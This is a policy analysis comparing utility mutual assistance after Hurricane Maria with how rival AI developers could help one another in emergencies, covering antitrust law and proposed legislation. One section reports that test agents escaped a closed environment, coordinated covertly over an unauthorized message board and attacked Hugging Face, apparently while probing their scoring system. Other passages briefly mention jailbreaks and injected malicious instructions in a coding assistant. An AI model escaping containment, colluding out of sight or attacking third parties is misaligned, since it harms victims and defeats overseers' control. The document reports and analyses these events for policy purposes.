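PREPA's letter of 31 October changed the industry's position. EEI welcomed the request, saying it "now allows our industry on the mainland" to give full support, according to The Bond Buyer's *Electric utility associations promise help to Puerto Rico*. The industry wrote back to Ramos the same day, promising crews, materials and experts but warning of considerable logistical challenges (American Public Power Association, 2017).

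Two industry specialists arrived on 3 November to assess the damage and help plan the work. Until then nobody had clear control of the whole repair effort. PREPA and the governor wanted the utility to stay in charge, but the federal oversight board also sought control, and the dispute hampered the work, according to T&D World's *Power Restoration Continues in Puerto Rico After Whitefish Contract Canceled*. On 22 November the governor made one of the two specialists Power Restoration Coordinator. He set up a management structure, and teams to run it arrived in December. The industry began sending its main force of crews and equipment in January.

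FEMA brought PREPA, the Corps, the contractors and the visiting utilities into a unified command. Its leaders decided which repairs came first, made sure crews could reach the sites and worked out what materials the work required. Each organization kept its own workers and source of money.

New York's crews arrived sooner than the rest of the industry's. They came under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement that lets one state's governor ask another for help. Puerto Rico's governor had asked New York for help immediately after the storm, but the first group only assessed damage. On 29 October he asked New York and Florida for more help. New York had 88 lineworkers on the island by 17 November and 332 by 1 December. Its utilities were unfamiliar with the compact's accounting and procedures but still started fairly quickly.

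GAO credits EEI and APPA with arranging the industry's help and does not mention the ESCC. The council may have discussed the response privately, but there is no good public evidence of how much it contributed. The ESCC could not have ended the six-week wait on its own, because it cannot request or send crews.

### Who did the work, and at what cost?

PREPA collected weekly counts of lineworkers, which GAO published. Adding up the counts from 3 November to 18 May gives each group's approximate share of the labour. The counts leave out the first six weeks after the storm.

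| Source of lineworkers | Highest weekly count | Share of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Army Corps and its contractors | 3,077 | 39% |
| PREPA's own staff | 1,127 | 27% |
| PREPA's contractors | 1,001 | 21% |
| Utility mutual aid | 942 | 7% |
| New York's utilities | 366 | 6% |

Costs are harder to compare. The Corps had committed about $1.5 billion to its contracts by the end of June 2018. In October, federal officials estimated the bill at $405 million for mutual aid from investor-owned utilities and $232 million for New York's help, and put commitments to Cobra at about $1.2 billion. Dividing by the labour counted gives roughly $41,000 per lineworker per week for both the Corps and New York, and $59,000 for mutual aid. Mutual aid was not necessarily the most expensive choice, because the Corps' contracts also covered materials, power plant repairs and generators, and the mutual aid and New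 York totals were estimates, not final bills. GAO later calculated that federal agencies provided about $3.9 billion in total to restore power.

Nobody can say how many customers each group reconnected, because a Corps crew might repair a transmission line that carried no power to homes until PREPA's staff fixed the local wires. But repairs sped up as the workforce grew. The share of customers with power rose by 12.5 percentage points in the 28 days to 31 January and by 17.5 points in the next 28 days, a 40% increase in pace. The average number of lineworkers rose by 41%. Mutual aid accounted for somewhat more than half of the extra workers and the Corps for most of the others, so neither can be credited with the whole improvement.

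### Did the late request prolong the blackout?

Many critics blamed PREPA for not calling the mainland utilities at once. The effect of the delay can be roughly estimated from GAO's worker counts. If PREPA had asked on the day of the storm and crews had taken just as long to arrive after the request, about 900 lineworkers would have started 41 days sooner and added about 5,300 worker-weeks. All restoration workers on the island together worked roughly that much in the last two weeks of March, so the island might have reached 95% restoration about two weeks earlier.

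On the more generous assumption that those 900 lineworkers had arrived by 3 November, they would have added 11,700 worker-weeks before February. The island might then have reached 95% about four weeks earlier, at the start of March instead of the end.

Both estimates assume that the extra crews would have had poles, wire and someone to direct them, which was often untrue that autumn. The estimates could also be too low, because the industry might have sent far more than 900 people if PREPA had asked early, although many crews were still busy in Florida after Irma. An average also doesn't reflect that reconnecting a hospital in October is worth more than reconnecting a house in March.

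The other explanation is that mutual aid depends on a solvent host utility, assured payment and easy transport, and Puerto Rico had none of these. Federal officials later noted that PREPA had no credit line or mutual aid agreements when Maria struck. FEMA found that some people involved in the state compact doubted Puerto Rico could repay the states that helped, though some states were willing to send help anyway.

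Transport alone can't explain why most utility crews came so late. Contractors for PREPA and the Corps faced the same sea crossing and had 985 lineworkers on the island by 3 November. Trucks and materials were hard to ship, which surely limited how many crews could work, but mainland lineworkers could still get there well before February.

PREPA was still bankrupt when the mutual aid crews arrived, but by then it had made a formal request and signed an agreement, a coordinator was in charge, and the federal government was covering the cost. An insolvent utility can apparently get mutual aid if someone else gives the responding utilities good reason to expect that they will be paid and the work will be organized.

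Recovery in the US Virgin Islands, which Irma and Maria also hit, supports this view. The utility there was insolvent too, and the storms damaged more than 90% of its overhead lines. It used both contractors and mutual aid, restored power to 90% of customers by Christmas and finished by 8 March. But it had only about 55,000 customers and far fewer miles of line to repair. FEMA had committed about $14,000 per customer there by July 2018, compared with about $2,100 in Puerto Rico. Mutual aid can therefore reach an insolvent island utility, but the comparison does not show how quickly it would have restored power in Puerto Rico.

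The two explanations also overlap, because PREPA's lack of money both made it reluctant to ask other utilities for help and left the island with weak lines and few spare parts. An earlier request would probably have helped, but the evidence can't show how much of the delay would have remained if PREPA had asked promptly while still short of money.

### Hurricane Fiona in 2022

Puerto Rico had a new grid operator when Hurricane Fiona blacked out the island on 18 September 2022. LUMA, a private company, had taken over transmission and distribution in June 2021. PREPA still ran power plants, as Bahramirad (2022) explained to Congress on LUMA's behalf.

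LUMA had about $130 million of spare materials on the island, more than five times the stock before Maria. It used more than 2,500 workers, including 221 extra lineworkers from local contractors and one of its parent companies, according to its report to the regulator, *Introduction* (2022). It stayed in contact with EEI, APPA and a Caribbean utility association in case it needed more crews. DOE's *Situation Update* (2022) described calls between LUMA and PREPA to coordinate mutual assistance "as needed".

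Fiona affected about 1.5 million customers. According to APPA, LUMA reported that it had restored power to 90% of them by 1 October. That took 13 days, compared with 168 days after Maria, probably mostly because Maria, a Category 4 hurricane, did more damage than Fiona, a Category 1. By LUMA's count, Fiona damaged 35% of transmission line segments and 56% of distribution feeders, the lines that carry power from substations to neighbourhoods.

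Fiona is therefore weak evidence that the new operator had solved the problems of 2017, or that it was right to rely so little on outside crews. Rivera reported that about 600,000 customers still had no power after eight days, and that some mayors organized their own crews to put up poles and lines. More lineworkers might have shortened the wait, especially in the south and west, where the damage was worst.

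In a more recent review, GAO also found that the government had not fully documented who was responsible for what in rebuilding the grid, and that no formal body brought together all the Puerto Rican and federal organizations involved. Outages had become more frequent, and in April 2025 the whole island lost power for almost two days.

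## How do AI developers cooperate in emergencies now?

Frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have agreed to warn one another about certain dangers, but they have no known agreement to lend each other staff, computing power or tools in an emergency. Each developer handles its own incidents, with help from contractors and sometimes from government. Antitrust law is part of the reason, though people disagree about how much it matters.

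### What six companies agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
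- Threats are attempts to steal or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and what signs they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Members may use what they learn for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. If Microsoft tells Meta about a jailbreak, for example, Meta can check its own model for the same flaw and train it to resist the jailbreak, but Meta can't use the information to make its product more attractive to customers.

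The agreement led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies in its first year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The brief gives no examples or figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share.

Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the forum, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. The forum wants to add more developers and is exploring how to share information with government. It defends the agreement's narrow scope by arguing that members will keep taking part only if the information is useful to the teams that receive it. But a small developer whose model has the same flaw as Meta's may never be warned.

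### Warning, reporting and responding

The May brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a developer finds that a model under test has been contacting outside computers without permission.

Information sharing means that a developer tells other developers what warning signs to look for. It is voluntary and can happen before any harm occurs. Incident reporting means notifying a government body, which the law often requires once an event meets a defined threshold. Incident response is the urgent work of stopping the model, finding the cause and repairing the damage.

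The forum warns that badly designed reporting rules can discourage sharing. If a warning to a rival triggered a duty to report to a regulator, companies would probably send fewer warnings. The forum therefore wants companies to share information about near misses through voluntary channels, and wants the law to require reports only for precisely defined incidents. Its members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition, but the concern about early warnings is reasonable.

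The affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response. The brief lists outside lawyers, forensic consultants, cybersecurity contractors and government agencies as possible helpers. It does not mention rival developers, whose staff are the most likely to understand a similar model.

### Could one developer lend another staff or computing power?

The FMF agreement covers only information. A few other arrangements come closer to mutual assistance, but none is a plan for emergencies.

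OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the charter doesn't define such a project or specify how close it must be. The terms are left to later agreements. A developer with an urgent problem could not rely on this promise.

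Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including some rivals, access to its Claude Mythos model before any public release so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The group included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own models, but not OpenAI or Meta. Madhavi Singh warns in ProMarket that the project could break antitrust law by giving large companies a security advantage over smaller competitors. The project is meant to protect software from attackers, not to help a developer that has lost control of a model.

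OpenAI and Anthropic also ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. In an emergency involving an unreleased model, visiting experts would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

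The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them that day. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage.

The victim therefore announced the attack four days before the developer traced it to its own systems. It is unclear whether the two companies were in contact before then. Hugging Face was not an FMF member, so it could not use the forum's agreement to warn the developers. A utility that needs crews after a storm knows that its lines are down, but here even a wider warning network would have helped only if someone had suspected that an AI developer's test was the source.

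The best-documented outside help came afterwards. On 26 August, OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood, two AI safety research organizations, published their own reviews. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

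This coordination makes a response harder, because stopping one agent may leave hundreds of others working on the same plan. The reviews came six weeks after the attack, too late to contain it, though they could help prevent another. It is unclear whether any rival developer offered help in July.

OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on the next model, Astra. By mid-September it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The intrusion may have prompted those talks, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

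### Why a joint delay is riskier than a warning

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", which means they do not ask whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Suppose developer A finds a jailbreak and warns developer B. Both fix the flaw and continue to compete on price, quality and release dates, so a court would probably find little harm. Now suppose they agree to delay their next models for three months while they look for a fix. Customers have to wait, and neither company risks falling behind the other. Such an agreement restricts output, so a court could treat it as illegal per se.

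Arguing that the delay made people safer might not help, even under the rule of reason. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition.

| What a developer does | Antitrust risk today | Would the 2026 bill protect it? |
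|---|---|---|
| Delays its own model, without an agreement | Low | No need |
| Warns a rival about a dangerous flaw | Usually low | Yes |
| Lends a rival staff or equipment to contain an incident | Depends on the details, but the 2015 cyber law protects help with cybersecurity threats | Yes |
| Agrees with a rival to delay new models | High | Yes, after written notice to the Justice Department |
| Exchanges prices with a rival | High | No |

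The risk ratings are rough, since a court would look at the exact terms of any agreement.

Companies used to have more guidance. In 2000 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as outdated. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on a replacement.

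Existing law offers partial substitutes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint delay.

Companies can also describe a plan to DOJ and ask for a business review letter, in which DOJ states whether it intends to object. Just Security argues that this often takes months, far too long in an emergency. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, DOJ expedited several of these letters for companies supplying protective equipment and medicine. It could presumably do the same for AI developers if they told it early enough what kinds of help they might need.

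### Is antitrust law the main obstacle?

The best evidence that antitrust fear matters comes from distillation, which means using a model's answers to copy it. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which might look like ordinary heavy use. Developers could probably spot such a campaign more easily if several of them compared network addresses and prompt patterns.

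Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, testified that US models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. He said that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Developers could also slow distillation by limiting early access to their best models. But if three developers have equally capable models and only two restrict access, a lab can distill the third developer's model. All three would have to agree to restrict access, and that agreement might be illegal.

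Current and former antitrust officials doubt that developers need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads DOJ's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety and security. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson called requests for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use one to keep out smaller ones.

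Private lawyers and economists partly agree. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

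Even the developers seem to have taken different positions on whether they need an exemption to cooperate. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible because talking about safety is much less risky than agreeing to slow down.

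Distillation is harder to explain, because exchanging signs of fraud looks much like the cyber threat sharing that officials have long encouraged. Company lawyers may be too cautious. Countering distillation could also mean jointly refusing to serve certain customers, which a court might see as a boycott. DOJ's reassurance also doesn't prevent a customer or a state from suing.

Many of the sources have a stake in the answer. Meserole speaks for the large developers, and the Just Security article was written by people who helped the sponsors with the 2026 bill. They also acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation. The 2015 law already lets companies lend each other staff to deal with a cybersecurity threat, and utilities built their Cyber Mutual Assistance programme soon after it passed. AI developers have had the same legal protection but have no known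 equivalent programme. Fear of antitrust law therefore explains the lack of joint delays much better than it explains the lack of a plan to lend experts after a break-in.

### A bill to protect help and delays

On 23 July 2026, three days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, members of both parties introduced a bill to create an antitrust safe harbour. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

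- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils or weaponizes AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down.
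- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that makes one of those outcomes much more likely.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to AI in a way that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks, and it defines assistance to include software, hardware, data and personnel. If an incident like the July intrusion happened again, Anthropic could send OpenAI 20 engineers and lend it computing equipment without notifying anyone first. Both companies would have to act in good faith and only to reduce the risk. They would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what they learned, so Anthropic's engineers could not take OpenAI's research methods back to Anthropic.

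Before jointly delaying models, companies would have to send DOJ a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the delay. They would not need DOJ's approval or a reply, so they could act the same day, which makes the protection useful in an emergency. But the notice would stay secret and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay, so the public would have little chance to object to a pause that lasts too long.

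If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they met the conditions. A court could treat their purpose as exclusive only if other motives played an insubstantial part. That could be hard to show, because almost any joint delay also relieves commercial pressure on the companies. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the cooperation was likely to increase the risks overall.

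The safe harbour would permit help but not require it. It would not settle who pays the 20 engineers, who supervises them or who is liable if they make things worse. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets, liability and export controls among the legal problems, besides antitrust, that companies would need to manage when coordinating a slowdown.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, had nine sponsors, six Republicans and three Democrats, and went to the Judiciary Committee. Google and several technology and policy groups support it. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

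The bill's best chance of passing may be as part of the annual defence bill, but reports of its progress are unclear. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable) relayed a Bloomberg report that the defence bill included the legislation. Neither report establishes what the final version will contain, and lawmakers were still negotiating it on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

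A narrower bill from October would have federal officials write guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

### What the federal government has done

The government plans an AI information sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security, which would circulate warnings about AI security across critical industries, much as the E-ISAC does for utilities. It had not opened when Singh described it in 2026, and there is no clear sign that it has since. Gold Eagle, the programme that uses AI to find software flaws, now sends companies some warnings, but it deals with weaknesses in their systems, not with a developer that has lost control of a model.

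Federal officials have had more influence over when companies release models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. A 2026 executive order also asks developers to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release, though the review is voluntary. If several developers wanted to offer 60 days, each might fear losing customers by waiting alone, but an agreement to wait together would raise the antitrust problem again.

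The government has also used compulsion, placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and its more restricted Fable model for 18 days because of concerns about what they could do. Such an order avoids the antitrust problem because the government decides to restrict the product, rather than a group of competitors. But the controls did not require Anthropic and other developers to help each other.

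In August, the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, and lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

The broadest public commitment is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Only four of them belong to the FMF, and two FMF members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

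Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will keep its models from unexpectedly getting into other computer systems, as happened in July. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for these controls and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

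These commitments could prevent some emergencies, but none of the published deadlines is for helping another company. The accord is also not legally binding, so a company that misses a deadline risks little beyond criticism.

Congress may add legal duties. Representative Lori Trahan is revising a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand reporting of safety incidents and require audits of AI systems that help build new ones. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. The caucus would use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find the cause and advise Congress, but it would have no engineers to send.

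## Which approach would suit rival AI developers?

Through industry-led coordination, AI developers could share warnings much as utilities do. Lending one another staff would be harder because it might strengthen a competitor, and they probably couldn't enforce a joint pause without a public authority.

### Who has compared AI with the grid?

Several authors compare AI with the electricity industry, but they look mainly at NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards. Christopher Covino, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), suggests turning the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and developers' existing safety commitments into a similar body under government oversight. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) also names NERC as a model for what it calls a frontier AI regulatory organization.

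*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) comes closer to addressing emergencies. It argues that developers plan to prevent disasters but not to respond to them together. It cites the federal lead agencies for infrastructure sectors as one example of how to organize a response, but doesn't discuss lending crews.

No published work appears to compare AI emergencies with mutual assistance or the ESCC. The comparison below is therefore an inference from how utilities behave, and there are very few examples of AI emergencies to apply it to. It also differs from the NERC proposals, which concern standards that can make emergencies rarer but don't determine who helps when one happens.

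### Six conditions behind mutual assistance

| Condition | Utilities | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Little direct rivalry | Mostly met | Not met |
| Interchangeable skills | Met for local lines, less so for control systems | Partly met |
| Visible damage | Met for storms | Often not met |
| Harm that seldom strikes everyone at once | Usually met | Depends on the cause |
| Assured repayment | Usually met | Met for wages and computing, not for lost secrets |
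| Long practice | Met | Not met |

Rivalry is the biggest difference between AI developers and electric utilities, and competition already weakens developers' safety promises. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee because it saw little sense in acting alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI cut the time it spends testing models before release.

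Engineers' skills only partly carry over from one AI developer to another. Someone who has trained one large language model would understand much about another, but many of the details needed to judge its risks are trade secrets or know-how that only insiders have. A visiting engineer could probably start analysing malicious software quickly, but would take much longer to find a fault in an unfamiliar training system.

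Damage to an AI system can also be hard to see, and a developer can't ask for help with a problem it hasn't noticed. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how an attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, in July 2025. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had contained the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI noticed its own part in it.

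Whether harm affects everyone at once depends on its cause. Many AI products rely on a few models with overlapping training data, so ARI warns that one flaw could cause failures in many places. Every developer would then want its experts working on its own systems. But stolen model files or an escaped agent might at first affect only one company. Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 was closer to a storm, since the damage was local and data centres elsewhere could take over some of the work.

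Large developers should be able to repay each other easily for wages and computing time, but nobody has agreed on a price for a training method that a visiting engineer happens to see.

Developers also have almost no practice at helping each other. Mengesha points out that other industries built trust over decades, while AI developers need to build it before the disasters that usually prompt such efforts. Companies can start fixing this with joint exercises, and can write repayment terms in advance. Rivalry matters most because they can't agree to end it.

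### When helping a rival costs too much

The repeated-game model of utilities shows how much rivalry could matter. Helping is worthwhile when the unreimbursed cost, c, is no more than d/(1 − d) × (pb − qc). With the earlier values (p = 0.2, q = 0.6, b = 20 and d = 0.9), a utility with an unreimbursed cost of 1 has good reason to help.

If rivalry raises c to 10, the right-hand side becomes 9 × (4 − 6) = −18, so cooperation fails.

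The result is negative, so the threat of exclusion no longer works. Membership costs the company an average of 6 a year and brings it 4, so it would be better off outside. Being more patient (a higher d) doesn't help, because it only gives future losses more weight.

The result depends partly on the assumption that others ask for help three times as often as the company does. If they ask equally often (q = 0.2), the right-hand side becomes 9 × (4 − 2) = 18, and helping is worthwhile even at a cost of 10. But this holds only if developers expect to deal with each other for many more years. If a company thinks one firm may soon win the race and d falls to 0.8, the right-hand side drops to 4 × 2 = 8, which is below the cost of 10, and cooperation fails again.

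Repayment and confidentiality rules could both lower c. Suppose the cost of 10 consists of 2 for staff and computing power, 3 for secrets the visitors give away as they work, and 5 for the advantage a rival gains by recovering sooner. Repayment at cost removes only the 2, leaving c = 8. Helping is still not worthwhile, because the right-hand side is 9 × (4 − 4.8), or −7.2. If strict confidentiality rules also remove the 3, c falls to 5 and the right-hand side rises to 9. Helping is then worthwhile, but only if a refusal has at least a 56% chance of leading to exclusion.

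Developers could reduce the remaining burden by limiting help to containment, such as shutting down runaway agents or preserving evidence, and leaving the host to get its own product back on the market. They could also pay in advance for a shared reserve of independent investigators and computing power, so that no developer would have to send its own engineers. Utilities pay for Grid Assurance's stock of transformers in much the same way.

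Shared danger also gives a developer more to gain from helping a rival. An outage in Louisiana doesn't spread to Missouri, but a runaway AI system could attack the company that declined to help stop it, or lead to new restrictions on the whole industry. This is the best reason to expect more cooperation than the model predicts, at least when developers agree that the danger is real.

### Warning, helping and stopping

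Sharing warnings is the easiest task for industry to lead. A developer that describes a new attack gives up little, and the others can check their own systems without giving outsiders access. The main weakness is that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out some developers. A neutral intermediary could reach them and reduce the antitrust risk, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests for safety research. The federal group for sharing software vulnerabilities already includes developers of open-source models, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

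Rival AI developers could lend each other help, but they would need more than an informal promise to pay each other back. They would have to agree in advance on what visiting helpers may see and do, and it would be better if those helpers didn't compete with the host.

A joint slowdown is different again, because each company gains by carrying on while the others stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does. If only one pauses, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Whatever one developer does, the other gains more by carrying on, so both carry on and get 1 instead of 3.

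A fine of more than 2 for breaking the pause would make pausing the better choice if cheaters were always caught. With a fine of 4 and a 40% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is only 1.6, so breaking the pause is again the better choice. The companies could threaten to resume work if a rival did, but that also requires knowing what the rival is doing.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a way to check for undeclared training runs without revealing the content of the work to the auditor. The auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen AI chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

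More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement argues that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. But the signatories don't agree on the details. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction.

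Mutual assistance offers little guidance here, since it never asks the helper to stop selling power.

### The case for industry-led coordination

Industry's strongest claim to lead is its expertise. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a handful of companies hold most of the technical knowledge about advanced AI, and the government is still catching up. Officials who wanted to send the right engineers to a compromised developer would have to ask other developers whom to send.

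Companies may also act faster if they don't have to wait for an agency. Ball doubts that traditional regulation can adapt quickly enough, and favours competing private bodies that the government authorizes and developers choose to join. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer developers to voluntarily design any system for coordinating their pace before the government steps in. Working together could also build trust, since companies that depend on each other have more reason to avoid hostility.

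Industry leadership might also protect developers from political misuse of emergency powers. ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models using unspecified criteria. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, adds that the President can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so giving emergency powers to such an agency offers little protection. A developer may delay asking for help if it expects the request to lead to a ban on its model.

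The best reply is that companies can't be neutral about their rivals. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen (a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency), Tabassi and Duffy, argues that industry can't supply its own neutral convener. It compares companies that pay for their own evaluation with the banks and other issuers that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In an emergency, a developer might exaggerate the danger of a competitor's model to keep it off the market, or play down a flaw that its own model shares. Voluntary coordination also does nothing about a company that refuses to join.

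### The case for government direction

A government could bind that company too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a dangerous model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Belfield would let regulators halt training runs that break the rules and make access to advanced chips depend on compliance. He also explores a project led by the US and its allies that would carry out the largest training runs itself.

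Government is also better placed to verify a joint pause, because it can inspect data centres and punish false reports. Its orders avoid the antitrust problem. Voters and courts can hold officials to account, at least when the officials' decisions are public. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that a standard without enforcement is only a suggestion, and calls for governments and civil society to help write the standard.

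These are mostly arguments for controlling what developers build and release. Neither Amodei nor Belfield appears to propose that officials order one developer's engineers to work for another. Officials could probably use the Defense Production Act to give a compromised developer priority for a cloud company's computing power, because the cloud company already sells it. The Act would be harder to apply to a rival's engineers, as it would be to another utility's line crews, because their employers don't offer their services for sale.

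The most serious objection is that officials could use strong powers badly because they don't understand the technology or have political motives. Thomas calls interventions such as the export controls on Anthropic's Fable model episodic and reactive. Clear triggers, time limits and quick court review would help, although the Campbell coal plant shows how long an order can stay in force while a court considers it.

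Centralizing access creates another danger. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body able to test every company's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

### A council of AI chief executives

An AI version of the ESCC would bring developers' chief executives together with senior officials. Choosing its members would be easier than it is for the ESCC, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and each could have a seat. The council could agree on whom to call at each company, receive classified warnings and plan exercises. Like the ESCC, it couldn't make anyone send help.

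An AI council modeled on the ESCC would first need a federal counterpart. AI is not among the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so no agency has the role that DOE has for energy. ARI wants the President to designate AI as a sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* quotes Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, who expects agencies to fight over authority because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy.

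Developers may not have to wait for that to end. Hayden notes that ANCHOR-CI, the new framework for advisory councils, lets CISA call urgent meetings and add individual companies to existing sectors. An AI council could start that way. But a meeting of nearly all the main competitors would need antitrust lawyers and a strict agenda.

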